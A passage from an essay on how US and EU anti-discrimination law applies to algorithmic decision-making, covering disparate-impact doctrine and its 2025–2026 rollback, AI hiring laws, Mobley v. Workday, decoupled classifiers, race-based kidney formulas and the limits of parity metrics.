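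*Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned a verbal test for police recruits in the District of Columbia, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. This time White wrote for the majority, which held that unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution. Challengers must prove a discriminatory purpose, though they can use the effects as evidence of that purpose. White worried that a test based only on effects would endanger ordinary taxes, fees and licensing rules, many of which burden poor people more. He also rejected any reading of *Palmer* that made purpose irrelevant.

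Under these rulings, a statute can forbid a disparity that the Constitution allows. A city can violate Title VII without intending to discriminate if it uses an irrelevant hiring test that rejects Black applicants at a higher rate. If the city distributes a service that no such statute covers, the same unintended disparity may give residents no claim. The three judges who upheld South Carolina's teacher examination in 1977 applied the constitutional standard from *Davis*.

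### Limits on treating groups differently

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 confirmed that employers can be liable for disparate impact, but it also banned one of the most direct ways to remove it, which is to change the scoring for one group. The act prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Before the act, some public employment offices had been reporting applicants' test scores as percentiles within their own racial group, a practice called race-norming.

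In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam for fire lieutenants that 58 percent of white candidates and 32 percent of Black candidates passed, a ratio of about 0.54. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court held that discarding the scores because of race was disparate treatment. To do so lawfully, the city would have needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case, and a failed four-fifths test was not enough.

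The Constitution is less strict about sex than about race, but a state still needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification" to exclude women. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the state defended the all-male Virginia Military Institute by creating a separate leadership program for women at a private college. The women's program had no comparable military training, fewer degree options and far less prestige, and its host college had an endowment of $19 million, compared with the institute's $131 million. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared the program to the separate Texas law school in *Sweatt* and rejected it as a remedy.

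Virginia had also argued that most women would not want the institute's harsh methods. Ginsburg accepted that this might be true, but held that it could not justify excluding the women who did want them and could meet the standards. She expected the institute to adjust housing and some physical training after admitting women. The ruling therefore required equal access but not identical treatment in every respect.

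The Court was stricter about race in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that in a competition for limited places, a benefit for some applicants is a burden on others. He also noted that Black students made up between 10.0 and 11.7 percent of those admitted to each Harvard class from 2009 to 2018, and he treated that narrow range as a sign of racial balancing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that "Ignoring race will not equalize a society that is racially unequal." The ruling still allows universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

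### The dispute over effects tests

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal funds.

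On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. According to Mealey's *Justice Department Says EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Are 'Unconstitutional'* (2026), the office objected that the guidelines allowed liability for effects alone and "pressure employers to engage in race-based decisionmaking". The opinion would keep disparate impact as a way to expose hidden intent, with an employer liable only when the effects support "a strong inference of intentional discrimination", as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

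Several agencies acted on the opinion or on the same policy.

- On June 30 the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse the Supreme Court decisions that allow some such plans.
- In July the government's personnel office, OPM, removed the 1978 guidelines from its rules for federal hiring.
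- The EEOC also voted in July to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that companies with at least 100 employees have filed since 1966.
- In October it dropped its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported.

The EEOC has now sent the White House, for review, a proposal to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that the EEOC had not yet issued one. The rescission would not bind the other agencies that use the guidelines.

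None of this repeals the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC, so workers can still bring disparate-impact suits. A later administration could also withdraw the opinion. The more lasting threat is that employers will make the same arguments in court. Justice Antonin Scalia had already questioned in *Ricci* whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were compatible with equal protection.

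Critics of effects tests are right that a numerical threshold can encourage employers to adjust their hiring to meet it. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas makes a similar argument about the annual reports, saying they may encourage employers to discriminate. The business necessity defense reduces this pressure, because an employer can keep a well-validated test whatever the ratio. But validation costs money, and an employer may find it safer to hire to meet the threshold.

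The case for effects tests is that neutral rules can preserve an exclusion that nobody can prove was intended. The lower courts in *Griggs* had found no discriminatory purpose, even though Duke Power introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. Under the June 2026 opinion, the plaintiffs would have had to persuade a court to infer such a purpose. An intent requirement is even harder to meet with AI. The health program disadvantaged Black patients because it ranked patients by predicted cost, apparently without anyone intending that result. A rule limited to intent would miss errors of that kind, including ones a company could fix at little cost.

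Ending the annual reports would make either approach harder to apply. The EEOC has used them to choose its priorities and support some investigations, and a pattern of unequal hiring can be evidence of intent as well as effect.

### What current law asks of AI systems

The main laws differ in whether they require anyone to compare groups at all.

| Law | Quantity compared | Groups | Tolerance | Who checks |
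|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal protection clause | The rule officials apply to each person | Mainly races and sexes | Almost none for race, some for sex | Courts |
| Title VII | Selection rates | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | No fixed limit; 0.8 is a warning sign, and employers can justify a gap | EEOC, private plaintiffs, courts |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates, or shares scoring above the median | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | None set | Independent auditor, city agency |
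| Colorado's SB 26-189 | None | None | None | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider chooses how to examine bias | Groups protected by EU law | None set | Provider, then national authorities |

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it within the previous year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, which the city calls the "impact ratio." For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. If 55 percent of men and 44 percent of women score above the median, women's impact ratio is 0.80. This ratio may be a poor measure of who gets an interview, because an employer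 that interviews only the top 5 percent could have a ratio near one at the median and a very low one at its actual cutoff.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply. It does not cover age or disability, or require a test of whether the tool picks capable workers. Auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data and, under some conditions, pool records from several employers. Pooling can hide gaps in individual positions, as in the pymetrics study.

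Compliance seems to have been poor. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its tool does not influence decisions enough to be covered. Employers have a reason to decide this, since publishing a low ratio could lead to a Title VII suit.

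*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day but matter little if the city seldom finds violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

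Colorado first tried a broader approach with its 2024 AI act, which would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact, and to assess their systems every year. It set no numerical limit. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 when they could not agree on changes, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge halted enforcement after Elon Musk's xAI challenged the act. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, according to Enterprise DNA.

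On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and the annual assessments, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). A company must tell people when it uses automated technology in a consequential decision and give them information within 30 days of an adverse outcome. In some circumstances, people can correct their data and ask for human review. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) adds that companies must keep records for three years and may get 60 days to fix a violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

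These rights could help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they are unlikely to reveal a difference between groups, because each rejected applicant sees only their own case. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the court's stay on enforcement covers it too. LawFuel reports that the stay will last until two weeks after a ruling on a motion xAI has not yet filed. Mills reports that Connecticut has instead barred employers, since October 2026, from defending against a discrimination claim on the grounds that an AI made the decision.

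The European Union still requires companies to look for bias in high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 10 of its AI Act, providers must examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. They must then take "appropriate measures" against the biases they find.

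The act does not prescribe demographic parity, equalized odds or any of the other metrics. Separate EU equality laws prohibit indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact, unless the practice has an objective justification. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. Technical standards could eventually make the duty more specific, but ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* notes that they are unfinished.

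These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, and the rules for the listed high-risk uses now start on December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They had been due to start in August 2026.

The amendments also expanded access to the data needed for bias tests. European privacy law generally restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which makes it difficult to compare groups. A new Article 4a lets providers use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the version published at ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*, extends this to systems that are not high-risk. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This permission leaves open whether a provider may then apply different cutoffs to different groups.

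### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American test of these rules for AI began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact to proceed (BIN 1340 Dayton, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it.

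In May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let applicants over 40 join the age claim together. Under the order, they must prove that a specific practice caused a significant disparate impact. Lin found that they had plausibly alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The claim compares the rates at which the software favors older and younger applicants, and the order gives no threshold for the difference other than "significant".

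Individual stories cannot establish those rates. Plaintiffs say that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of an offer, about 400 of every million people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time by chance alone.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to split it into individual suits and to refuse to certify nationwide classes for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. Of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, Workday says 112 had enabled a feature and nearly 500 had not, and that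 applicants describe the same rejections or silence from both groups. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it. These are one side's claims. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The case is a useful test of Kim and Eisler's argument, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was written for. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action against Wal-Mart because thousands of managers had made pay and promotion decisions in their own ways, so there was no common practice to challenge. An algorithm applies one process to everyone. Investigators can rerun it with altered inputs, and plaintiffs can propose a specific alternative, such as removing a feature. Kim and Eisler think the obstacle for plaintiffs is a lack of information.

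The missing age data support that last point. But Workday's account also suggests that the same algorithm can be used differently from one employer to the next. If employers configure it differently and give its scores different weight, plaintiffs may have to show its effects job by job. Lin answered in 2025 that applicants share an injury if biased recommendations put them all on an unequal footing, however much each employer relied on the recommendations. That reasoning is persuasive for people the software scored, but much less so for anyone it didn't score.

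### Whether a developer may correct for group differences

If a developer finds that its hiring program disadvantages Black applicants, the simplest correction in the technical literature is to set a separate cutoff for each group, but this may be unlawful. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts would probably see most such corrections as affirmative action. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's practice of giving underrepresented minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale, which had the same effect as lowering their cutoff by 20 points. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans separate cutoffs on employment-related tests, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing decisions on race.

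Accurate statistics about a group do not necessarily justify treating its members differently. The Supreme Court struck down a higher drinking age for men even though 2 percent of young men had been arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of young women. It also barred pension plans from charging women more than men, although women live longer on average.

Race may be only one of a program's many inputs, but that was true at Michigan too. A developer could instead use race during training and remove it before deployment, which looks more neutral. Ho and Xiang think this carries less legal risk but can make the program worse. In their example, minority students avoid elective computer science courses because they feel unwelcome, so the number of these courses an applicant took predicts job performance well for the majority and hardly at all for the minority. A program that cannot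 take group membership into account will overlook capable minority applicants. A court might also object to substitutes for race, such as names, if the purpose was racial.

Ho and Xiang find a legal basis for adjusting algorithms by race in cases on government contracts, where courts have allowed explicit racial preferences if a government can show a strong basis in evidence that it helped cause the disparity. The correction must match the government's share of responsibility. If group B scores ten points lower on average, and an agency can show that its own past discrimination caused four of those points, it could justify a four-point adjustment. Unlike most parity metrics, this approach gives developers a reason to find out what caused a gap.

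The approach also leaves much uncorrected, as Ho and Xiang acknowledge. An agency that trained its program on a technology company's biased records might be unable to adjust for bias it did not create. In the example, six of the ten points would remain, whoever had caused them. The approach applies most directly to governments, and the doctrine was unstable even in 2020. The approach is still available after the *Harvard* decision, but its scope is narrow. The decision ended the diversity rationale but still recognized an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Weeks later, a federal judge in Tennessee stopped a contracting program from presuming that members of certain minorities were disadvantaged.

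Other scholars think they classify too many corrections as affirmative action. Hellman argues that using race to decide which other traits a program should rely on need not be disparate treatment if the finished program applies the same standard to everyone. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that removing a flaw from a model does not give anyone a preference, because no applicant is entitled to the flawed version. *Ricci* offers some support, since the Court objected to discarding scores after firefighters had spent months preparing, but not to the test designers' efforts to include minority firefighters in their study of the job.

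How defensible a correction is therefore depends on its timing and form. Changing individual scores or cutoffs by race is the hardest to defend. A developer has a stronger defense if it compares several models before deployment, chooses one that is equally accurate with a smaller gap, and applies a single cutoff to everyone. Better labels and more representative data are also easier to defend, since their justification does not depend on reaching a racial ratio. These methods may not close the whole gap, and the Supreme Court has not yet decided how much a developer may consider race while looking for them.

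## How far the comparison with segregated schools holds

Several scholars have compared algorithms to Jim Crow, the South's segregation laws. *Algorithmic Jim Crow* (Hu, 2017) applies the comparison to immigration and security screening. Segregation laws separated people at the start and promised them equality afterwards. Automated screening reverses the order, which Hu calls "equal but separate". Everyone goes through the same database checks, and discrimination enters later, in how officials design the system, interpret its results and act on them.

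Suppose an agency compares every traveler's photograph with a watch list, and the software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 people from group A and 5 in 10,000 from group B. Of a million innocent travelers from each group, officials would stop 100 from group A and 500 from group B, although everyone had the same check. Hu warns that courts may uphold such results, because equal protection law does not cover categories such as a high threat score. Huq (2019) similarly argues in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* that constitutional doctrine often fails to address racial problems with algorithms used in policing, bail and sentencing.

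Hu's description fits the South's teacher examination better than its schools. After lawsuits against pay openly based on race, South Carolina gave Black and white teachers the same test and then put far more Black teachers in the lowest pay grade. "Equal but separate" is therefore older than computers. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, describes a similar shift across American society. Jim Crow policies applied openly to all Black Southerners, but racial inequality now often persists under neutral rules, so researchers who look only for a racist designer can miss its causes.

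### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green (2022) calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* because it examines one decision in isolation. A tool that perfectly predicted which defendants would reoffend before trial would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. But if discrimination has created conditions that raise crime in Black communities, as Green argues it has, courts that relied on the tool would still jail Black defendants at a higher rate.

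Green proposes two responses, which together make up a substantive kind of algorithmic fairness. The relational response reduces inequalities before the decision, and the structural response reduces how much depends on it. In college admissions, the first would mean giving Black and white children equally good schooling, and the second would mean creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree. For pretrial detention, Green suggests better access to education, welfare and housing as the relational response and jailing fewer people as the structural one. Algorithms could help with either, for example by speeding up the clearing of old criminal records or directing support to high-risk defendants.

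The relational response would remove the mathematical conflict between metrics only once the groups' base rates converged, which could take generations. Judges would still need a rule for defendants in the meantime. The structural response can work sooner. Suppose a court wrongly labels 200 of 1,000 Black defendants and 100 of 1,000 white defendants as high risk, and jails them all. If nine-tenths of the wrongly labeled defendants in each group face minor charges, and the court stops jailing people for those charges, it will wrongly jail 20 and 10 instead. A test based on ratios would show no progress, because the ratio is still two to one, but 270 fewer people would be wrongly jailed. Green reports that several places have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending.

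Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, find the same narrowness in how the United States carried out *Brown*. White Southerners set up private schools, housing discrimination made desegregation less effective, and officials dismissed qualified Black teachers when they merged schools. Keswani and Celis argue that fairness methods fail in a similar way, by correcting one decision and ignoring the inequality around it. Their claim that this failure comes from the anti-classification principle is less convincing, because many of these methods set a different cutoff for each race, which a judge applying that principle would strike down.

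### Metrics that preserve past bias

In 2020 England could not hold its final school exams because of the pandemic, so the exam regulator used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm relied on each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with weak results could get a lower grade than she deserved. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, reports that this disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils. After a public outcry, officials used teachers' predictions to raise grades. Wachter and colleagues point out that this did nothing about the inequalities that had held some schools back.

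"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" classifies fairness metrics by whether a program that reproduces its training labels perfectly is guaranteed to satisfy them. Metrics it is guaranteed to satisfy are "bias preserving", and those it might fail are "bias transforming". Suppose an employer hired 40 of 100 qualified men and 20 of 100 equally qualified women. A program that copied those decisions exactly would satisfy equalized odds, because its error rates would be zero for both sexes, but it would fail demographic parity. Of 20 metrics in a 2018 review, 13 were bias preserving, including equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration.

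The name "bias-preserving" can mislead, because a label may contain no bias. If scans and biopsies show that 10 percent of older patients and 1 percent of younger ones have a cancer, a diagnostic program should reproduce that difference. Wachter and colleagues also accept that bias-transforming metrics can do harm, for instance when demographic parity leads a bank to lend to people who cannot repay.

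Some bias-transforming metrics are also easy to satisfy without changing much. Conditional demographic parity requires equal treatment of the groups only among people who match on a chosen factor, such as salary. South Carolina's pay schedule would pass if that factor were the teacher's certificate grade. Wachter and colleagues recognize that developers may choose convenient factors, and want them to publish their choice so that regulators and the people affected can challenge it. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues tested demographic parity on three standard datasets and concluded that whether the result is legally fair depends on the case and the justification offered.

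### Separate models for separate groups

The closest parallel to separate schools is a separate model for each group, which computer scientists call a decoupled classifier. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) shows why a single model can serve one group badly. In its simplest example, a high value on one feature means "yes" for everyone in the majority and "no" for everyone in the minority. Two separate models would make no mistakes. A single linear model gives each feature only one weight, so it cannot do better than random guessing for both groups at once, even if group membership is one of its features.

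Dwork and colleagues' method trains several models for each group, each approving a different number of people. It then picks the combination that scores best on a formula in which the developer has to state how much accuracy to trade for parity. They warn that a badly chosen formula could turn the method into a tool for discrimination, and that the law in some places forbids separate models for decisions such as hiring.

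Separation can also hurt a small group, because its model has fewer records to learn from. The published version, *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (2018), tested the method on dozens of public datasets, with an arbitrary yes-or-no feature standing in for race or sex. On a number of the datasets, a single model did significantly better than separate models that each learned only from their own group. Letting each model also learn from the other group's records, with less weight, often fixed this. The separate law school offered to Heman Sweatt had its own, smaller library, but a developer can let both models learn from all the records.

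Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, set two conditions for using separate models. Let R_z(h) be the error rate of model h on new cases from group z. If h_z is the group's own model, h_0 is a pooled model that ignores group membership, and h_z′ is any other group's model, then

R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_0) and R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_z′).

Each group's own model must be at least as accurate for its members as the pooled model, and at least as accurate for them as every other group's model. The first condition is called rationality and the second envy-freeness. The table shows error rates in an example where the same features predict opposite outcomes for the two groups, and group A has slightly more records.

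| Approach | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 33% | 67% |
| Pooled model, forced to be equally accurate | 50% | 50% |
| Separate models | 33% | 33% |

The second and third rows both pass a parity test on accuracy, but separate models are much better for everyone. Ustun and colleagues reason that most people in each group would then disclose their group membership even if they could withhold it.

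Segregated education fails these conditions if they are applied to the quality of education instead of accuracy. Sweatt had reason to envy the students at the University of Texas. George McLaurin would have been better off without a separate row, so his treatment fails the comparison with a pooled arrangement. Oklahoma's matching of the tangible factors does not satisfy the conditions, because they depend on what the separated person would prefer.

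The conditions protect groups, though, so a patient whom the pooled model diagnoses correctly may still get a wrong diagnosis from a model that is more accurate for the group overall. Checking the conditions also takes a lot of data. Under the guarantee that Ustun and colleagues prove, confirming an advantage half as large takes four times as many records from each group. Their method therefore splits people only where the data support it. It might train one model for young men, another for older men and a third for all women. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims to meet the same two conditions without using sensitive attributes, by training a program to decide which model each person gets.

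### Race in kidney formulas

Medicine offers the strongest case for separate treatment, because a more accurate result can directly help the patient. Doctors use a patient's age, sex, and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A lower estimate means worse kidney function. According to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, the standard 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients.

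Suppose a clinic refers patients for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A white patient with that result qualifies, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level has an estimate of 23.2 and would not qualify until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.3. If the multiplier reflects a real difference between the groups, both patients reach the cutoff at the same stage of disease. Otherwise, the Black patient has to wait longer and become sicker than the white patient before qualifying.

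In 2020 two American kidney organizations formed a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function (eGFR). *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes what some called a "duel over accuracy". One side thought dropping race would be an unscientific concession, while the other thought treating race as a simple yes or no was unscientific. The task force recommended removing race in 2021, and the national transplant network required a new race-free equation from July 27, 2022.

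The new equation changed results for some patients much more than for others. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the old and new equations on 21,617 people in Amsterdam. Estimates of kidney function fell for participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and rose marginally for everyone else. Slightly more people of African ancestry counted as having kidney disease, but overall classification barely changed.

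A lower estimate of kidney function can harm patients, because doctors also use it to set drug doses. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* raises the concern that Black patients could get too little chemotherapy or miss the cutoff for clinical trials. It cites a study of 340 Black cancer patients in which deleting the race term from the 2009 equation changed the recommendation for up to 18 percent of them, depending on the drug. Deleting the term probably lowers estimates more than switching to the refitted 2021 equation does. For diabetes drugs, a study of 300 Black patients found that switching to the 2021 equation made little difference.

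Ustun and colleagues assume that people prefer the more accurate model, but the direction of the error also matters here. Overestimating kidney function hurts a Black patient who needs a transplant, while underestimating it hurts one who needs chemotherapy. Black patients as a group could therefore reasonably prefer one equation for transplant decisions and another for chemotherapy.

A clinic that applies a race multiplier also has to decide who counts as Black, much as the Louisiana conductor did. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that one research consortium studied African Americans, while another recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. A multiplier estimated from one population may not suit another.

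*Brown*'s objection applies only partly to these formulas. A multiplier in a laboratory's software carries no public message like the one Chief Justice Warren saw in segregated schools, since it does not physically separate patients and they may never learn of it. Its effects on treatment are a better reason for concern. If the multiplier delayed transplants for Black patients, it worsened the position of a group that already had less access to care, which an anti-subordination reading of *Brown* condemns. That reading would give little reason to forbid a race-specific formula that reliably improved Black patients' treatment, though an anti-classification reading might still forbid it.

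The choice may also be avoidable. Laboratories can measure a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, and researchers have built race-free equations that use it alone or together with creatinine. If a better measurement gives accurate results for everyone, the formula doesn't need to include race.

### Where the comparison weakens

Southern states compelled segregation by law, so a Black child could not attend the white school. A person rejected by one lender's program can usually apply to another lender. This difference shrinks when many employers buy the same software, and it disappears when the government is the user. People cannot decline a border check or choose a different court, so Hu's examples and COMPAS are closer to segregation than most commercial programs are.

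Intent is a larger difference. White officials built the segregated system to keep Black people in a lower position. The health program that ranked patients by cost seems to have disadvantaged Black patients by mistake, and its manufacturer helped to fix it. The lack of intent did not reduce the harm to patients who missed out on care. But a company that did not want the result is easier to persuade than a school board that did, and critics who call the program Jim Crow may lose the company's cooperation.

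Segregation was also public. Anyone who saw the signs, the separate entrances or the rail around McLaurin's seat could tell which group the state considered inferior. But applicants who get a low score from a program seldom learn what it was, let alone how other groups scored. This secrecy makes the treatment less humiliating but harder to challenge. Some systems do insult people directly, as when a chatbot mocks a user's background.

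Schools provide contact between students as part of their education, as the Court recognized in *Sweatt* and *McLaurin*. Loan applicants don't meet one another, so using separate models for different groups doesn't deprive them of such contact. The argument against segregated schools therefore has little force against most separate models. It does apply when a program decides who will be together, for example by assigning pupils to schools or choosing a university's students.

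A county with enough money and will could have equalized teachers' pay, term length, class size and buildings all at once. A lender whose groups have different base rates generally cannot equalize every error measure at once, however much it spends. It may therefore have to fail one metric to satisfy another, a mathematical constraint that school boards did not face.

Finally, people can test and change software easily. Kim and Eisler cite a study that had language models score about 361,000 résumés and got consistent results on racial and gender disparities. Nobody could rerun a school system with the pupils' races swapped. Repairs can also be fast. American transplant programs switched kidney equations on a set date, while South Carolina spent years on new buildings and still did not make its schools equal. But one faulty update can also affect every customer at once.

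Cheap testing helps only if someone outside the company can do it. Southern states published their school figures by race, but companies rarely publish results by group. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers send in fictitious applicants and sue over what they find, requiring companies to report outcomes by group, and letting regulators audit overall results. Each of these measures would cost far less than equalizing a school system.

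### Parity metrics as alarms

Defenders of parity metrics can reply that they never offered a metric as a full account of justice, though most of this criticism assumes they did. They see a metric as an alarm that shows people where to look. Some of the critics partly agree. Wachter and colleagues say the choice of metric matters less when people use it to investigate a system than when they use it to make decisions. Green keeps the standard metrics for cases where the data do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not worsen one.

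*Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* shows with a classroom example why an alarm should not become a target. A teacher wants to reduce errors and also the gap between two groups of students. If a and b are the groups' error rates, the teacher might try to minimize

(1 − λ)(a + b) + λ|a − b|,

where λ is the weight on the gap. Suppose group A gets 10 percent of answers wrong and group B gets 30 percent wrong, and nothing the teacher can do this term will help group B. With λ at 0.4, the total is 32. Misteaching group A until it also gets 30 percent wrong would raise the total to 36, so the teacher leaves group A alone. With λ at 0.6, the total is 28, and misteaching group A lowers it to 24. Once λ passes one half, the formula rewards harming the stronger group. The gap in errors is still a good reason to find out why group B is struggling.

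The reply is correct but incomplete, because an alarm is useful only if it detects the problem and someone responds. Nothing a court could count would have revealed McLaurin's separate row, and testing the health program against patients' bills could also have missed the problem. For decades, few people with the power to act responded to the published gaps in Southern school spending.

Organizations also have a strong incentive to treat the absence of a measured disparity as proof that a system is fair. A vendor wants to advertise a passed audit, and a regulator with few staff may be glad to accept it. Morse, arguing for Louisiana in *Plessy*, similarly presumed that the railway cars were equal.
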